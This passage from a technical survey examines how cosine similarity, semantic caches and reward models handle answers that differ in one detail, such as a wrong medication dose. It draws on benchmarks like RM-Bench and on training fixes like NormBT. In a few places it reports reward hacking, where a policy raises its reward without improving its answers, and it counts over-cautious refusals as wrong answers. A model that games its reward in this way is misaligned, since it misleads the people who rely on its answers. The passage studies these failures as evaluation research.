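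The same problem arises with questions in semantic caches, which save money by storing earlier answers and reusing one when a new question is close enough to an old one. A parent who asks about a child's dose could then receive the adult limit. *Similarity Is Not Validity* (2026) explains that no threshold is safe when a question that needs a different answer has a higher cosine similarity to the old question than a harmless paraphrase does, because any threshold that accepts the paraphrase also accepts the other question. In *TweakLLM* (2025), about 10% of reused answers were wrong for pairs of Quora questions at a threshold of 0.70. A stricter setting with an added re-ranking model cut that to 3%, but the cache then found a match for only about a fifth of the questions it could have answered.

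These error rates may be overestimates. *Synchronous Verified Semantic Caching* (2026) rechecked reuses that the datasets had labelled wrong and estimated that 81% to 88% of them were acceptable. If that held for TweakLLM's questions, the true rate would be nearer 2% than 10%. Caches can also learn a separate rule for each stored answer. *Semantic Caches for LLM Web Services Leave Their Error Budget Unspent* (Cui, Ma and Tang, 2026) found that one such system, vCache, made only 12% to 55% of the errors its operators had allowed. But an error budget counts every mistake equally, so a cache can stay within it and still return the wrong dose.

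Using similarity as a training reward would pull a policy toward the wording of the reference. In *RSIMed*, the medical training project described earlier, embedding similarity makes up 5% of the reward, so a wrong dose that lowers the cosine by 0.02 reduces the reward by 0.001. With the untrained model in Adeola's test, a faithful rewrite would receive about 0.008 less reward than a false copy, so this part of the reward would favour the false copy. The judge's verdict and the exact-match component could easily outweigh such a small difference. None of these studies trained a policy on similarity, so they don't show how much of the bias a policy would learn.

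### Is the detail in the vector after all?

One defense of embeddings is that the fault lies with cosine similarity. It adds up agreement across hundreds or thousands of dimensions without giving any of them special weight, so a vector could clearly encode negation with little effect on the total. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) provides good evidence for this. In models that embed images and text together, it found that adding "not" shifted the text vector by 31% of its length, in broadly the same direction for different concepts.

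Cao used the idea to repair existing models without retraining them. The method takes a sentence, its paraphrase and its negation, and works out how much each dimension k adds to the cosine with the paraphrase minus what it adds to the cosine with the negation. Averaged over many examples and scaled so that the largest value is 1, this gives a score v for the dimension, and its weight becomes

w_k = exp(a·v_k) / Σ exp(a·v_j).

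With a = 0, all dimensions count equally. With a = 2, the most useful dimension gets about 7.4 times the weight of one that makes no difference. On the simple negations, average accuracy rose from 77.3% to 81.9%, while agreement with human similarity ratings fell by about one point. On a harder benchmark that mixes negation with antonyms and offers three choices, 200 training examples raised accuracy from 59% to 74%. The embeddings evidently contained the information, but about a quarter of the answers were still wrong.

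Other researchers have trained probes, which are simple classifiers that take the finished vectors as input. Adeola's probe on the original model distinguished entailment from contradiction in 87% of sentence pairs. But those pairs come from SNLI, where a single word can reveal the label, and the probe received each sentence's vector separately, so it may have learned some of those cues. For radiology, Prabhu and colleagues trained a linear probe on the stock Qwen vectors to detect which findings a report describes as present. It scored 0.841 out of 1 on a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms, compared with 0.861 with their specially trained vectors. Their separate probes for size, side and other attributes were almost perfect on short synthetic descriptions, but used only the specially trained vectors. The question remains unsettled for numbers. Deng and colleagues tried a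 probe, but all 13 fit statistics they report are above 1, which is impossible for a valid fit.

Training a probe requires labelled examples of the detail, so someone has to think of the detail first. A reward model is similar, since it also computes a vector and learns from examples how to turn it into a score.

Retraining the embedding has had mixed results. Ralev and colleagues added near-identical negatives to the training of four models. This lowered the cosines for negated and spatially reversed sentences, but ordinary search got worse by 8% to 9% on three models and by 40% on the fourth. Adeola's retrained model put the faithful rewrite first in 29% of cases, up from 0.4%, but became worse at recognising when one sentence follows from another. The radiology model, by contrast, improved both at search and in its ability to distinguish size and side. It was trained on millions of examples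 from a narrow subject, so the trade-off may be weaker for specialised models than for general ones.

Cosine similarity is suitable only when something else makes the final decision. It is good at finding the few texts on the right topic among millions, so Ralev and colleagues recommend using it to find candidates and then passing them to a separate verifier. Their best verifier was a small network that takes as input the cosine between every word of one text and every word of the other. A popular shortcut that keeps only each word's best match improved search, but it scored near-identical sentences as almost the same even when their meanings differed.

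The same staged approach suits minimal pairs. A cosine similarity of 0.99 between an answer and its reference is a good reason to compare the two word by word, but not to approve the answer. Speed is the main argument for keeping embeddings in the first stage. On one graphics processor, Prabhu and colleagues needed 8.8 seconds to compare 1,000 pairs of reports by cosine and about 46 minutes with GREEN.

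## How often do reward models rank the correct answer higher?

A reward model is trained on examples of better and worse answers, which can teach it which details matter, whereas cosine similarity has no such training. Researchers can test whether it learned this by checking if it scores a correct answer higher than a flawed one. RM-Bench (Liu et al., 2024) applies this test to subtle errors, using 1,327 prompts across chat, math, code and safety.

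### How RM-Bench makes its pairs

The chat pairs come closest to minimal pairs. Liu and colleagues took prompts from the chat benchmark AlpacaEval and removed those that didn't depend on facts about the world, such as "How are you feeling today?". OpenAI's GPT-4o answered the remaining 519. The researchers then had it corrupt its own answers, using a prompt with 23 worked examples of how to put an error into a sentence. In one example, the error is that the human knee has a third cruciate ligament. Human annotators checked that each original was right and that its copy contained an error, and 183 prompts passed. The dataset's statistics list only 129 chat prompts, although the published percentages fit 183, so later models may have been tested on a slightly different set.

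For math and code, GPT-4o attempted each problem several times. The researchers kept one attempt that passed an automatic check and one that failed, which gave 529 math pairs and 228 code pairs. One code problem is to round a number to the nearest integer, with halves rounded away from zero. The correct answer handles halves explicitly, while the wrong one calls Python's built-in rounding function, which rounds 14.5 to 14 instead of 15. That call alone causes the error, but the two solutions also differ elsewhere.

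The safety domain has two parts. In 284 pairs, the prompt is harmful, the correct answer is a refusal by GPT-4o, and the wrong answer is harmful text from an uncensored version of Llama 3.1. In the other 157, the prompt only sounds alarming, as with a question about killing an enemy in a video game, so the helpful answer is correct and an over-cautious refusal is wrong.

Each answer then appears in three styles. GPT-4o tends to write long answers with Markdown formatting, meaning headings, bold type and bullet points. The researchers had it remove the formatting to make a plain version, then summarise that to make a short one. Three correct and three wrong versions give nine comparisons per prompt:

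| | Wrong answer, short | Wrong answer, detailed | Wrong answer, detailed with Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer, short | normal | hard | hard |
| Correct answer, detailed | easy | normal | hard |
| Correct answer, detailed with Markdown | easy | easy | normal |

Easy, normal and hard accuracy are each the average of three cells. In a hard comparison, the wrong answer has the more elaborate style. Random guessing gives 50% accuracy in every case.

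### One wrong word against seven extra words

Liu and colleagues illustrate the problem with Schrödinger's cat, the thought experiment about a cat that is both alive and dead until someone looks. The correct answer has 24 words and says that the cat illustrates quantum superposition. A wrong answer replaces "superposition" with "entanglement", a different phenomenon, and keeps the other 23 words. A third answer repeats that error and adds seven words about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics. These are the scores from a reward model called URM-LLaMa-3-8B:

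| Answer | Reward |
|---|---|
| Correct | 4.48 |
| One wrong word | 4.47 |
| One wrong word, seven words longer | 4.66 |

The model scored the correct answer 0.01 higher than its near-copy, which would count as a success on a benchmark that only checks rankings. But under the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap of that size means the probability of preferring the correct answer is barely above 50%. The seven extra words raised the reward by 0.19, nineteen times as much as the error lowered it.

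Suppose those words would have added 0.19 to the correct answer as well. If c is the gap due to correctness and s is the gap due to style, the three kinds of comparison come out as follows:

easy: c + s = 0.01 + 0.19 = +0.20

normal: c = +0.01

hard: c − s = 0.01 − 0.19 = −0.18

Real rewards don't add up this neatly, but the sum shows why hard accuracy can fall far below 50%. A reward model with a strong style bias gets the easy comparisons right and the hard ones wrong, regardless of how much physics it has learned. The opposite bias also exists. A model that always chose the plainer answer would get 100% on hard comparisons and 0% on easy ones. SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct, one of the models in the 2024 test, scored 80.3% on hard chat comparisons and 72.9% on easy ones.

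Normal accuracy is therefore the best guide to performance on minimal pairs, though some of its pairs differ in more than the error. In chat, the detailed wrong answers average 406 tokens, about 16% longer than the correct ones at 351. The short versions of the cat answer differ in a single word, but in the detailed versions the correct answer also gives Schrödinger's nationality and the year 1935, which the wrong one omits.

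### From 2024 to 2026

Liu and colleagues tested nearly 40 reward models. The best, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, averaged 70.1%. Its accuracy depended heavily on the domain:

| Domain | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 94.7% | 80.0% | 33.9% |
| Math | 87.6% | 65.9% | 28.4% |
| Code | 75.9% | 56.9% | 30.7% |
| Safety, prompts that only sound alarming | 96.4% | 93.4% | 89.6% |
| Safety, harmful prompts | 98.9% | 98.8% | 97.2% |
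| Overall | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |

The overall hard accuracy of 46.6% became the benchmark's headline result because it is lower than guessing. Safety makes up a quarter of that average and raises it. Hard accuracy across only chat, math and code averaged 31.0%.

Those results are now history. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) introduced a series of reward models whose best member averages 96.0% with only 8 billion parameters. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, list the scores by difficulty:

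| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 90.3% | 78.0% | 54.8% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 91.9% | 85.7% | 70.1% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 97.0% | 95.0% | 86.5% |
| The same model with a larger training set | 97.6% | 96.9% | 93.5% |

This list doesn't split the scores by domain, but the standard scoring weights the four domains equally, so the overall score limits how low any one domain can be. With an overall hard accuracy of 93.5%, the lowest a domain could be is 74%, if the other three were at 100%. For the model at 86.5%, one domain could be as low as 46%.

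The biggest change was in the training data. The new series was trained on at least 26 million preference pairs, compared with about 80,000 for the older Skywork models. The starting model also matters, since two 8-billion-parameter models in the series differ by 16 points on hard comparisons.

Reward models trained on smaller datasets still score lower. Wang and colleagues trained one with 9 billion parameters on the older data, and its hard accuracy was 42.4%. *AdaJudge* (Miao, Liang and Du, 2026) trained several on about 40,000 pairs. The best averaged 66.9% on chat, 68.0% on math, 61.9% on code and 87.5% on safety, with a hard accuracy of 43.0%. A developer who picks a reward model without checking could easily choose one that ranks most well-formatted wrong answers first.

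Small differences between published scores don't mean much, because the same model can score differently in two sources. InternLM2-20B's hard accuracy is 50.7% in the 2024 paper and 62.8% in the later list. The rise to 93.5% is too large to explain that way, but it could partly reflect training on the test. According to *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026), Skywork removed 4,957 pairs from an earlier training set because they overlapped with prompts in RewardBench, an older benchmark. Malik and colleagues point out that RM-Bench draws on the same pool of prompts. After retraining, the model's RM-Bench average fell from 71.8% to 64.7%. Nearly all the loss was on easy comparisons, and hard accuracy did not drop (49.3%, against 46.6% in the 2024 paper). Memorised answers should have helped with both easy and hard comparisons, so losing them probably wasn't the main reason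 for the drop. Performance on previously unpublished prompts is a better check on the new series.

### Which scores bear on a single wrong detail

A safety score of 97% is no evidence that a reward model would notice 8,000 mg in place of 4,000 mg. A reward model can get the harmful-prompt pairs right just by recognising a refusal, and because the two answers come from different models, it could also infer the label from writing style. Liu and colleagues looked at a reward model that scores correctness and wordiness separately, and found that its correctness scores clearly separated right from wrong answers only in the safety domain.

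The math and code scores are more relevant, because both answers attempt the task and one gets it wrong. But a reward model could rank two separate attempts correctly because the wrong one has a clumsy method or a muddled explanation, without detecting the faulty step. Only the chat prompts, about a tenth of the dataset, have wrong answers made by editing the correct ones.

Hard accuracy can also rise without any improvement at detecting errors. Wang and colleagues reweighted the training pairs to reduce style bias. Hard accuracy rose from 42.4% to 56.6%, but easy accuracy fell from 87.6% to 73.6% and normal accuracy from 70.6% to 69.1%. The new model was less influenced by style but no better at telling correct responses from incorrect ones when the styles matched. A higher average can also hide a drop in hard accuracy. One of the small models that Miao and colleagues modified improved from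 58.0% to 59.8% overall while its hard accuracy fell from 34.7% to 21.1%.

By this standard, reward models have really improved since 2024. The best normal accuracy in the new series is 96.9%, compared with 74.7% for the 2024 leader, and removing a style bias alone wouldn't produce that gain. Some of the remaining errors may come from biases toward features that RM-Bench doesn't vary. For instance, Liu and colleagues noticed that one model strongly preferred code without explanation. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found persistent biases in five reward models, including the 8-billion-parameter Llama model from the new Skywork series.

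### Planted errors and natural ones

*RewardBench 2*, by Malik and colleagues, offers the check on new prompts. Its factuality test has 475 questions, taken from real conversations with chatbots that had not been released before. The evaluator has to pick the one accurate answer out of four. The benchmark also has a math test in the same format. These are some of the 2025 results:

| Evaluator | Factuality | Math |
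|---|---|---|
| LMUnit-Qwen2.5-72B (judge) | 87.2% | 72.7% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 84.6% | 77.6% |
| Claude Opus 4 (judge) | 82.7% | 74.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (judge) | 75.5% | 89.8% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, the 2024 leader on RM-Bench | 69.9% | 62.8% |

The new Skywork model also beats its predecessor on these questions, so its RM-Bench score isn't just a product of familiar prompts. Its 84.6% here isn't directly comparable to 95% on RM-Bench's normal comparisons, because the accurate answer has to score higher than three others. If those three comparisons were independent, getting each one right 94.6% of the time would give a score of 84.6%. They aren't independent, because all three involve the same accurate answer, so the true rate per comparison is probably between 85% and 95%.

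Small judges do much worse. In *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), judges with 4 and 8 billion parameters scored between 43% and 51% on factuality. Two of them, both trained for judging, each lost five to seven points when also given a list of grading criteria written by another model.

Malik and colleagues collected inaccurate answers that models wrote on instruction, and natural ones from models that were trying to answer correctly. They built trial versions of the test with one kind or both, and reward models scored lowest when all the inaccurate answers were natural. They suggest that reward models are good at detecting errors written on instruction. As with other planted errors, the wording may reveal them.

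Another possible reason is that some of the labels are wrong. Two language models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, checked the answers, and the researchers dropped the roughly 30% of items on which they disagreed. A mistake made on instruction is probably a real mistake, but the label on a natural one depends entirely on those two judges. If both sometimes made the same error, a reward model that ranked the answers correctly would be marked wrong. Either way, a reward model that gets 95% of RM-Bench's chat pairs right may do less well on the errors that chatbots make by themselves, because GPT-4o inserted the errors in those pairs on request.

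Most of the answers in *RewardBench 2* come from different models and differ in far more than one detail, so the factuality score measures knowledge more than sensitivity to a small change. When Malik and colleagues took all four answers from the same model, the difficulty did not clearly change.

### Does a better score lead to a better model?

Developers care about these scores because they hope that a more accurate reward model will train a better policy. Liu and colleagues tested this with four reward models and the policies trained on them. All the policies started from the same base model and were trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which adjusts a policy to earn higher rewards. RM-Bench accuracy had a correlation of 0.55 with the policies' results on math, code and safety tasks. The p-value was 0.07, which means that a correlation at least this strong would appear about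 7% of the time if there were no relationship. The original RewardBench had a weaker correlation of 0.21 in the same test, with a p-value of 0.51.

Liu and colleagues call the correlation strong in their abstract but moderate in their results. Moderate is the better description, since there were only four reward models. They also used hard accuracy for math and safety but normal accuracy for code, on the grounds that code answers tend to share a format. That reason is sensible, but being free to choose the measure makes a correlation easier to find. They caution that the correlation may not hold for other base models or training methods.

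Malik and colleagues ran larger tests and found that *RewardBench 2* scores predicted results well for best-of-n selection but poorly for PPO training. In the selection test, 113 reward models each picked one of 16 answers to every prompt. Their benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of their picks, and factuality was the most predictive part of the benchmark. The PPO test compared 17 reward models, starting from a policy that averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. Training with a reward model that scored only 55.6% on the benchmark raised this average to 60.7, while training with the highest-scoring one, at 72.9%, raised it to just 54.5. Of these two, only the first had the same starting model as the policy, which mattered more than accuracy.

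*R-Align* (2026) gives a similar example with two reward models that write out their judgments. They had comparable accuracy on three benchmarks, but the performance of a policy trained with one of them collapsed during training, even as its reward kept rising. None of these experiments measured how often the trained policies gave a wrong dose or left out a warning, so the effect of benchmark accuracy on such errors is unknown.

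### Errors inside long answers

RM-Bench's short chat answers average 40 tokens, about the length of the paracetamol example, but real medical advice is often several pages long. *Long-form RewardBench* (Huang, He et al., 2026) tested whether reward models can find an error in a long text.

They chose 100 instructions and had Gemini 2.5 answer each at eight lengths, from 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. They inserted a false statement or a harmful phrase into one copy of an answer. To control for the editing itself, they inserted a similar statement that was true or harmless at the same place in the other copy. The resulting 7,200 pairs differ only in the inserted text, so they are much closer to minimal pairs than most of RM-Bench.

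The researchers tested one reward model, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, and one judge, GPT-4o.

GPT-4o did fairly well on answers of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens, but generally got worse as answers grew longer. It was also more likely to miss errors in the middle than at the beginning or end, a pattern other researchers have found when language models read long documents. The reward model handled long answers better, but its accuracy depended strongly on the error's position and was highest near the end. Huang and colleagues suspect that its training is responsible. Both members of a training pair begin with the same instruction and differ only later in the text, so the model may have learned to give more weight to that part. Reward models also commonly compute the score from the vector at the last token, which, according to Miao and colleagues, makes them more sensitive to faults at the end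 than to earlier ones.

That weakness is a problem for medical answers. A chatbot asked for the maximum dose of paracetamol will probably give the number in its first sentence and follow it with paragraphs of general advice, which puts the dose where this reward model was least reliable.

The effect of length is harder to interpret because the number of insertions grew with it, at one per 1,000 tokens. Huang and colleagues say that this kept the density of inserted text constant, which suggests that an 8,000-token answer contained eight errors. If so, GPT-4o's decline is worse than it looks, because the longest answers gave it eight chances to notice something wrong. The reward model's steadiness would also be less impressive, since the extra errors might have made up for the extra text. But the number of pairs suggests that each insertion formed its own pair, with a single error. One hundred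 instructions, two kinds of error and 1 + 2 + … + 8 = 36 insertions per instruction would then make exactly the 7,200 pairs reported.

Both tested models date from 2024, and the Skywork model averaged 64.7% on RM-Bench. The newer Skywork series was tested only on the main part of *Long-form RewardBench*, where evaluators usually choose among four long answers that differ throughout. The series' 8-billion-parameter Llama model, which averages 92.8% on RM-Bench, scored 71.5% there. On long mathematical solutions, where it only had to choose between a right and a wrong one, it was correct 71.7% of the time, compared with 90.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which can reason in writing before it decides.

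## Why can a reward model give two such answers almost the same score?

The reward model that scored the two Schrödinger's cat answers 0.01 apart has a common design in which one linear layer turns a vector into a score. The arithmetic of that layer limits how far apart two scores can be. The usual training method also separates close pairs slowly.

### How far apart the scores can be

A reward model is usually a language model with a new last layer. The network computes a vector h(x, y) from the prompt and the response, normally at the last token. The linear layer multiplies each number in h by a learned weight, sums the results and adds a constant b:

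r(x, y) = w · h(x, y) + b.

For two answers with vectors h₁ and h₂, the constant cancels, so the gap between their rewards is

r₁ − r₂ = w · (h₁ − h₂).

Because a cosine lies between −1 and 1, a dot product can't be larger than the product of the two lengths, so

|r₁ − r₂| ≤ ‖w‖ × ‖h₁ − h₂‖.

The last term is the representation distance. If w has length 2 and the two paracetamol answers are 0.05 apart, their rewards can differ by at most 0.10. The Bradley–Terry formula then gives the correct answer at most a 52.5% chance of being preferred.

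This bound depends on the distance between the two answers' vectors, and sharing 39 words doesn't guarantee that the vectors are similar. Every layer of the network can combine the changed number with the question, so one digit could in principle move h a long way. Even if the vectors stay close, the scores could differ more as w grows. With a w of length 200, the same distance of 0.05 would allow a gap of 10.

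The gap also depends on the direction in which h₁ and h₂ differ. Suppose w is (3, 0). If h₁ − h₂ is (1, 0), the gap is 3. If it is (0, 1), the distance is the same but the gap is zero. A near-tie can therefore mean that the two vectors are almost the same or that they differ in a direction that w gives no weight, and which of these is true can't be determined from the rewards alone.

Near-identical answers probably have similar final vectors before reward training begins. The network was first trained to predict the next token, and it used the vector at the end of an answer to do that. Both paracetamol answers end with the same sentence about cold remedies, and the text that follows is likely to be much the same after either. Reward training has to make the dose matter at that position.

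### Two factors in the training signal

Let h₁ belong to the preferred response and h₂ to the rejected one, and write d for r₁ − r₂. The loss is −log σ(d), and its slope with respect to d is −(1 − σ(d)). Changing w changes d in proportion to h₁ − h₂, so the gradient for the linear layer is

−(1 − σ(d)) (h₁ − h₂).

Training moves w a small step in the opposite direction. The length of the step is proportional to

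(1 − σ(d)) × ‖h₁ − h₂‖.

The first factor, the prediction error, is near 0 for a pair that the model ranks correctly by a wide margin, 0.5 for a tie, and near 1 for a badly misranked pair. Accounts of the loss often mention only this factor. For example, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes it as implicit hard-example mining, since pairs the model confidently ranks correctly contribute little. *When Distance Distracts* (Xie, Bai and colleagues, 2026) points out that the second factor, representation distance, can counteract the first.

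Here are two invented pairs that a model misranks by the same amount, with a step size of 0.1:

| | Refusal against harmful answer | 4,000 mg against 8,000 mg |
|---|---|---|
| Reward gap before the step | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| Prediction error | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Representation distance | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| Length of the change in w | 0.12 | 0.012 |
| Reward gap after the step | −0.25 | −0.498 |

The dose pair's vectors are ten times closer together than the refusal pair's, so training on the dose pair changes w by a tenth as much. That smaller change is then multiplied by the smaller difference between the vectors, so the pair's reward gap improves by only a hundredth as much. If only the linear layer changed and the model trained on each pair separately, it would rank the refusal pair correctly after three steps and the dose pair after about 220.

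Each training step averages the updates from many pairs (256 in Xie and colleagues' experiments), so the far-apart pairs contribute most of the average. Xie and colleagues used stochastic gradient descent, which applies that average almost directly. Adam, a popular alternative, rescales the update for each weight, but this probably wouldn't remove the imbalance because the rescaling comes after the pairs have been combined.

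The linear layer is only a tiny part of the model. For the rest of the network, the gradient depends on how h₁ and h₂ each respond to a change in the network's parameters. If J₁ and J₂ are the tables of those responses, called Jacobians, the proof needs a smoothness assumption:

‖J₁ − J₂‖ ≤ L ‖h₁ − h₂‖, for some constant L.

In words, two answers with similar vectors must also respond similarly when the parameters change. Then the whole gradient is no longer than

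(1 − σ(d)) × k ‖h₁ − h₂‖, where k = √(1 + L²‖w‖²).

The relation is exact for the linear layer, but this upper limit depends on the assumption. A network could give two answers almost the same vector through different internal computations, and J₁ and J₂ would then differ a lot. Xie and colleagues therefore checked how closely the representation distance tracks the full gradient of the reward gap. The correlation was 0.93 for Google's gemma-2b-it, while for Meta's Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct it was 0.68 at the start of training and 0.93 a little later. The assumption seems reasonable for these two small models.

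### Which pairs are close

Xie and colleagues then measured real pairs from RewardBench, whose four categories are Chat, Chat-Hard, Safety and Reasoning. Among pairs with nearly the same prediction error, those with representations farther apart had larger gradients. Reasoning pairs had the smallest distances and the weakest gradients on average, while Safety and Chat pairs were much farther apart.

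Some of the Reasoning pairs are true minimal pairs. In one, a Go function should return the largest prime factor of a non-prime number n. The correct version tests whether each divisor j is prime. The wrong version differs by one letter, testing n instead of j, so the test always fails and the function returns 1.

The large distances in the Safety category don't show how far apart two answers that differ only in a dose would be, because the study's example again pairs a refusal with an answer that complies with a harmful request. Two answers that differ in one dose would probably be close together, like the Go programs, and give a weak training signal. This is an inference, because Xie and colleagues did not measure such a pair.

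A weak signal for close pairs is sometimes appropriate. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, warns that when responses are too similar, labels may become noisy and expensive. If an annotator chose between two equally good paraphrases almost at random, the model should learn little from the choice. But the standard loss treats that pair and the dose pair alike.

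### Removing the distance from the update

Xie and colleagues' remedy, NormBT, divides the distance out again. It multiplies each pair's loss by a weight:

weight = μ / (‖h₁ − h₂‖ + ε).

μ is a running average of the distances in recent batches, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. After each batch, μ becomes 0.9 times its old value plus 0.1 times the batch's average. Training treats the weight as a constant, so the model can't lower the loss by pushing vectors apart to shrink the weight.

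If μ is 1.0 in the invented example, the refusal pair gets a weight of 0.5 and the dose pair a weight of 5, so both now move w by 0.06. The dose pair's reward gap still improves by only a tenth as much as the refusal pair's, because its two vectors are still close together. NormBT equalises how much each pair changes the linear layer, but not how quickly the model learns to rank the responses in each pair.

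The researchers trained both small models on two datasets of about 80,000 pairs each. These are the accuracies on RewardBench:

| Base model and training data | Reasoning, standard loss | Reasoning, NormBT | Average, standard loss | Average, NormBT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-2b-it, Unified-Feedback | 75.4% | 80.7% | 72.3% | 73.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, Unified-Feedback | 71.7% | 76.9% | 75.2% | 77.0% |
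| gemma-2b-it, Skywork | 77.5% | 80.7% | 78.6% | 80.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, Skywork | 67.1% | 74.6% | 80.3% | 81.5% |

Where the NormBT and standard gemma models disagreed, NormBT's extra correct rankings were concentrated among the closest pairs, as the theory predicts. The Go program was one of them. In a repeat with five random seeds and half the data, the Reasoning gain was 5.2 ± 2.1 points, and Safety accuracy barely changed.

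When the weight used cosine similarity instead of distance, Reasoning accuracy was 75.4%, the same as with the standard loss. This fits the fact that the gradient depends on the difference between the vectors, not the angle between them. Label smoothing, a common method that assumes some labels are wrong, reduced accuracy to 72.3%. It weakens the signal from every pair, including those whose signal is already weak.

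The gains were much smaller on RM-Bench, where the researchers compared one standard model with its NormBT counterpart. Overall accuracy rose from 57.9% to 59.0%, and hard accuracy from 29.5% to 32.5%. Normal accuracy, the better guide to minimal pairs, rose from 59.5% to 60.7%. Code accuracy stayed at about 50%, although code supplied the study's best examples of close pairs. RM-Bench's code answers are separate attempts at a problem, so they may differ too much to benefit from NormBT.

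Representation distance explains only part of the problem, because correcting for it leaves most of the errors. The newer Skywork models made far larger gains with more and better training data. NormBT would also amplify the noise from annotators choosing at random between two paraphrases. Xie and colleagues removed pairs with identical ratings from their data, and they advise care with noisier datasets.

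### Rewards from a policy's own probabilities

A reward model doesn't have to use a linear layer. Any policy trained with DPO can serve as an implicit reward model, with the reward

r(x, y) = β log [ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ],

where π is the trained policy, π_ref is the reference model and β is a fixed constant. An answer gets a high reward if training has made it more probable than it was under the reference model. A model with a linear layer is, by contrast, an explicit reward model.

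With the implicit formula, the score gap between two answers isn't limited by how close their final vectors are. The log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. The paracetamol answers are identical up to the number, so the terms before it cancel, and the gap comes from the number and its effect on the probability of later words. Suppose training raises the probability of "4,000" at that point from 0.60 to 0.90 and lowers the probability of "8,000" from 0.20 to 0.05. With β at 0.1, the number alone adds 0.1 × [log(0.90/0.60) − log(0.05/0.20)], or 0.18, to the gap.

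Liu and colleagues found some support for implicit models on RM-Bench. They compared models trained on the same data with DPO and as explicit reward models, which they call sequence classifiers:

| Training data | Explicit | Implicit | Implicit, without the reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 60.1% | 62.1% | 54.4% |
| StackExchange | 56.9% | 59.9% | 53.6% |
| Nectar | 54.1% | 58.8% | 44.6% |
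| Chatbot Arena 2023 | 52.2% | 57.5% | 47.8% |

This advantage depends on the reference model. Without it, the reward also reflects how probable the wording was before preference training, which has little to do with whether an answer is right.

In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained explicit and implicit reward models to prefer four responses that agree with a statement over four that disagree, then tested them on paraphrases of those responses. The explicit models ranked every paraphrase correctly, while the implicit ones ranked about 2% correctly. The implicit models usually scored new wordings of agreement below disagreement.

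The cause is what each kind of training changes. With the network's vectors held fixed, a training step on an explicit model changes the reward of a new answer with vector h in proportion to h · (h₁ − h₂). This change depends only on the vectors, so an answer similar in meaning to the preferred response can gain reward even if the two share no words. For an implicit model, the change also depends on whether the tokens match. Probabilities at one position must add up to 1, so making one word more likely takes probability from others, including its synonyms. For example, training on "4,000 mg" could lower the reward for "4 g".

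Razin and colleagues also tested another explanation, that implicit models do worse because they must learn to write correct answers as well as recognise them. They trained models to identify routes that visit every point in a network exactly once and return to the start. The implicit model identified 99.3% of these routes on new examples but could not write a single correct one, which rules out that explanation at least for this task.

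Their larger experiment used six language models with between 1 and 8 billion parameters:

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | New examples of the same kind | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | The same, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | Math and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Math | New examples of the same kind | 97.1% | 97.2% |
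| Math | A different math test | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Math | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Math and code make up half of the RM-Bench average, while Liu and colleagues' training data included chatbot conversations and forum answers. Those data resemble the third row, where the implicit models also did better.

Other comparisons suggest that the base model matters too. In *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, Nikulkov (2026) trained explicit and implicit reward models from each of seven base models. On new pairs from the training dataset, the implicit models scored 6 to 11 points lower with every base model. On *RewardBench 2*, they scored 4 to 13 points higher with three of the smaller base models and 15 to 21 points lower with three others. In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) report 62.7% for an explicit model and 55.4% for a DPO model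 with the same 8-billion-parameter backbone, but their benchmark tests whether a response suits the style a user asked for.

None of these tests isolates the effect of changing a single detail. Sensitivity to exact tokens could even help a reward model distinguish two answers that share nearly all their words. It becomes a risk when the policy's wording differs from the training data, as it often will.

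### Separate scores for correctness and safety

A single reward score combines correctness, tone, length and everything else. Multi-objective reward models score each quality separately, so a wrong dose might lower the correctness or safety score without politeness offsetting the drop.

Liu and colleagues tested such a model, Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, and found that its correctness scores worked well only on the safety pairs. In math and code, the scores for right and wrong answers largely overlapped.

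Adding a new label isn't enough, probably because each score usually has its own weights but uses the same vector h, so the bound applies to each score separately. If the vectors for two doses almost coincide, the correctness score needs very large weights to separate them. Training directly on ratings has the same problem. Suppose annotators rate the correct answer 5 and the wrong one 1, and the model predicts 3 for both. With a squared-error loss, the gradients for the two answers are −4h₁ and +4h₂. Their sum is −4(h₁ − h₂), so most of the gradient cancels when the vectors are close.

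The scores may also overlap in what they measure. In an informal analysis of ArmoRM, an open reward model with 19 labelled scores, the rank correlation across 1,600 responses was 0.94 between helpfulness and correctness and 0.86 between safety and honesty (1 would mean identical rankings). The weight vectors were nearly at right angles, so the overlap probably comes mostly from h. Some correlation is also natural, because good answers tend to be good in several ways at once. But a safety score that tracks honesty and general quality is poor at detecting one wrong number in an otherwise excellent answer.

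Extra scores can still improve the shared vector. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, trained a single overall score and several attribute scores on the same h. Policies trained with this model were less prone to reward hacking, or raising the reward without improving the answers. The benefit remained when the researchers used only the overall score, so the attribute ratings had evidently changed the vector. When they trained two separate models and averaged their scores, the weaker attribute model worsened the choice among candidate answers. They did not test single-detail errors. For those, the ratings would need to include pairs in which correctness changes and nearly everything else stays the same.

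### Scoring every token

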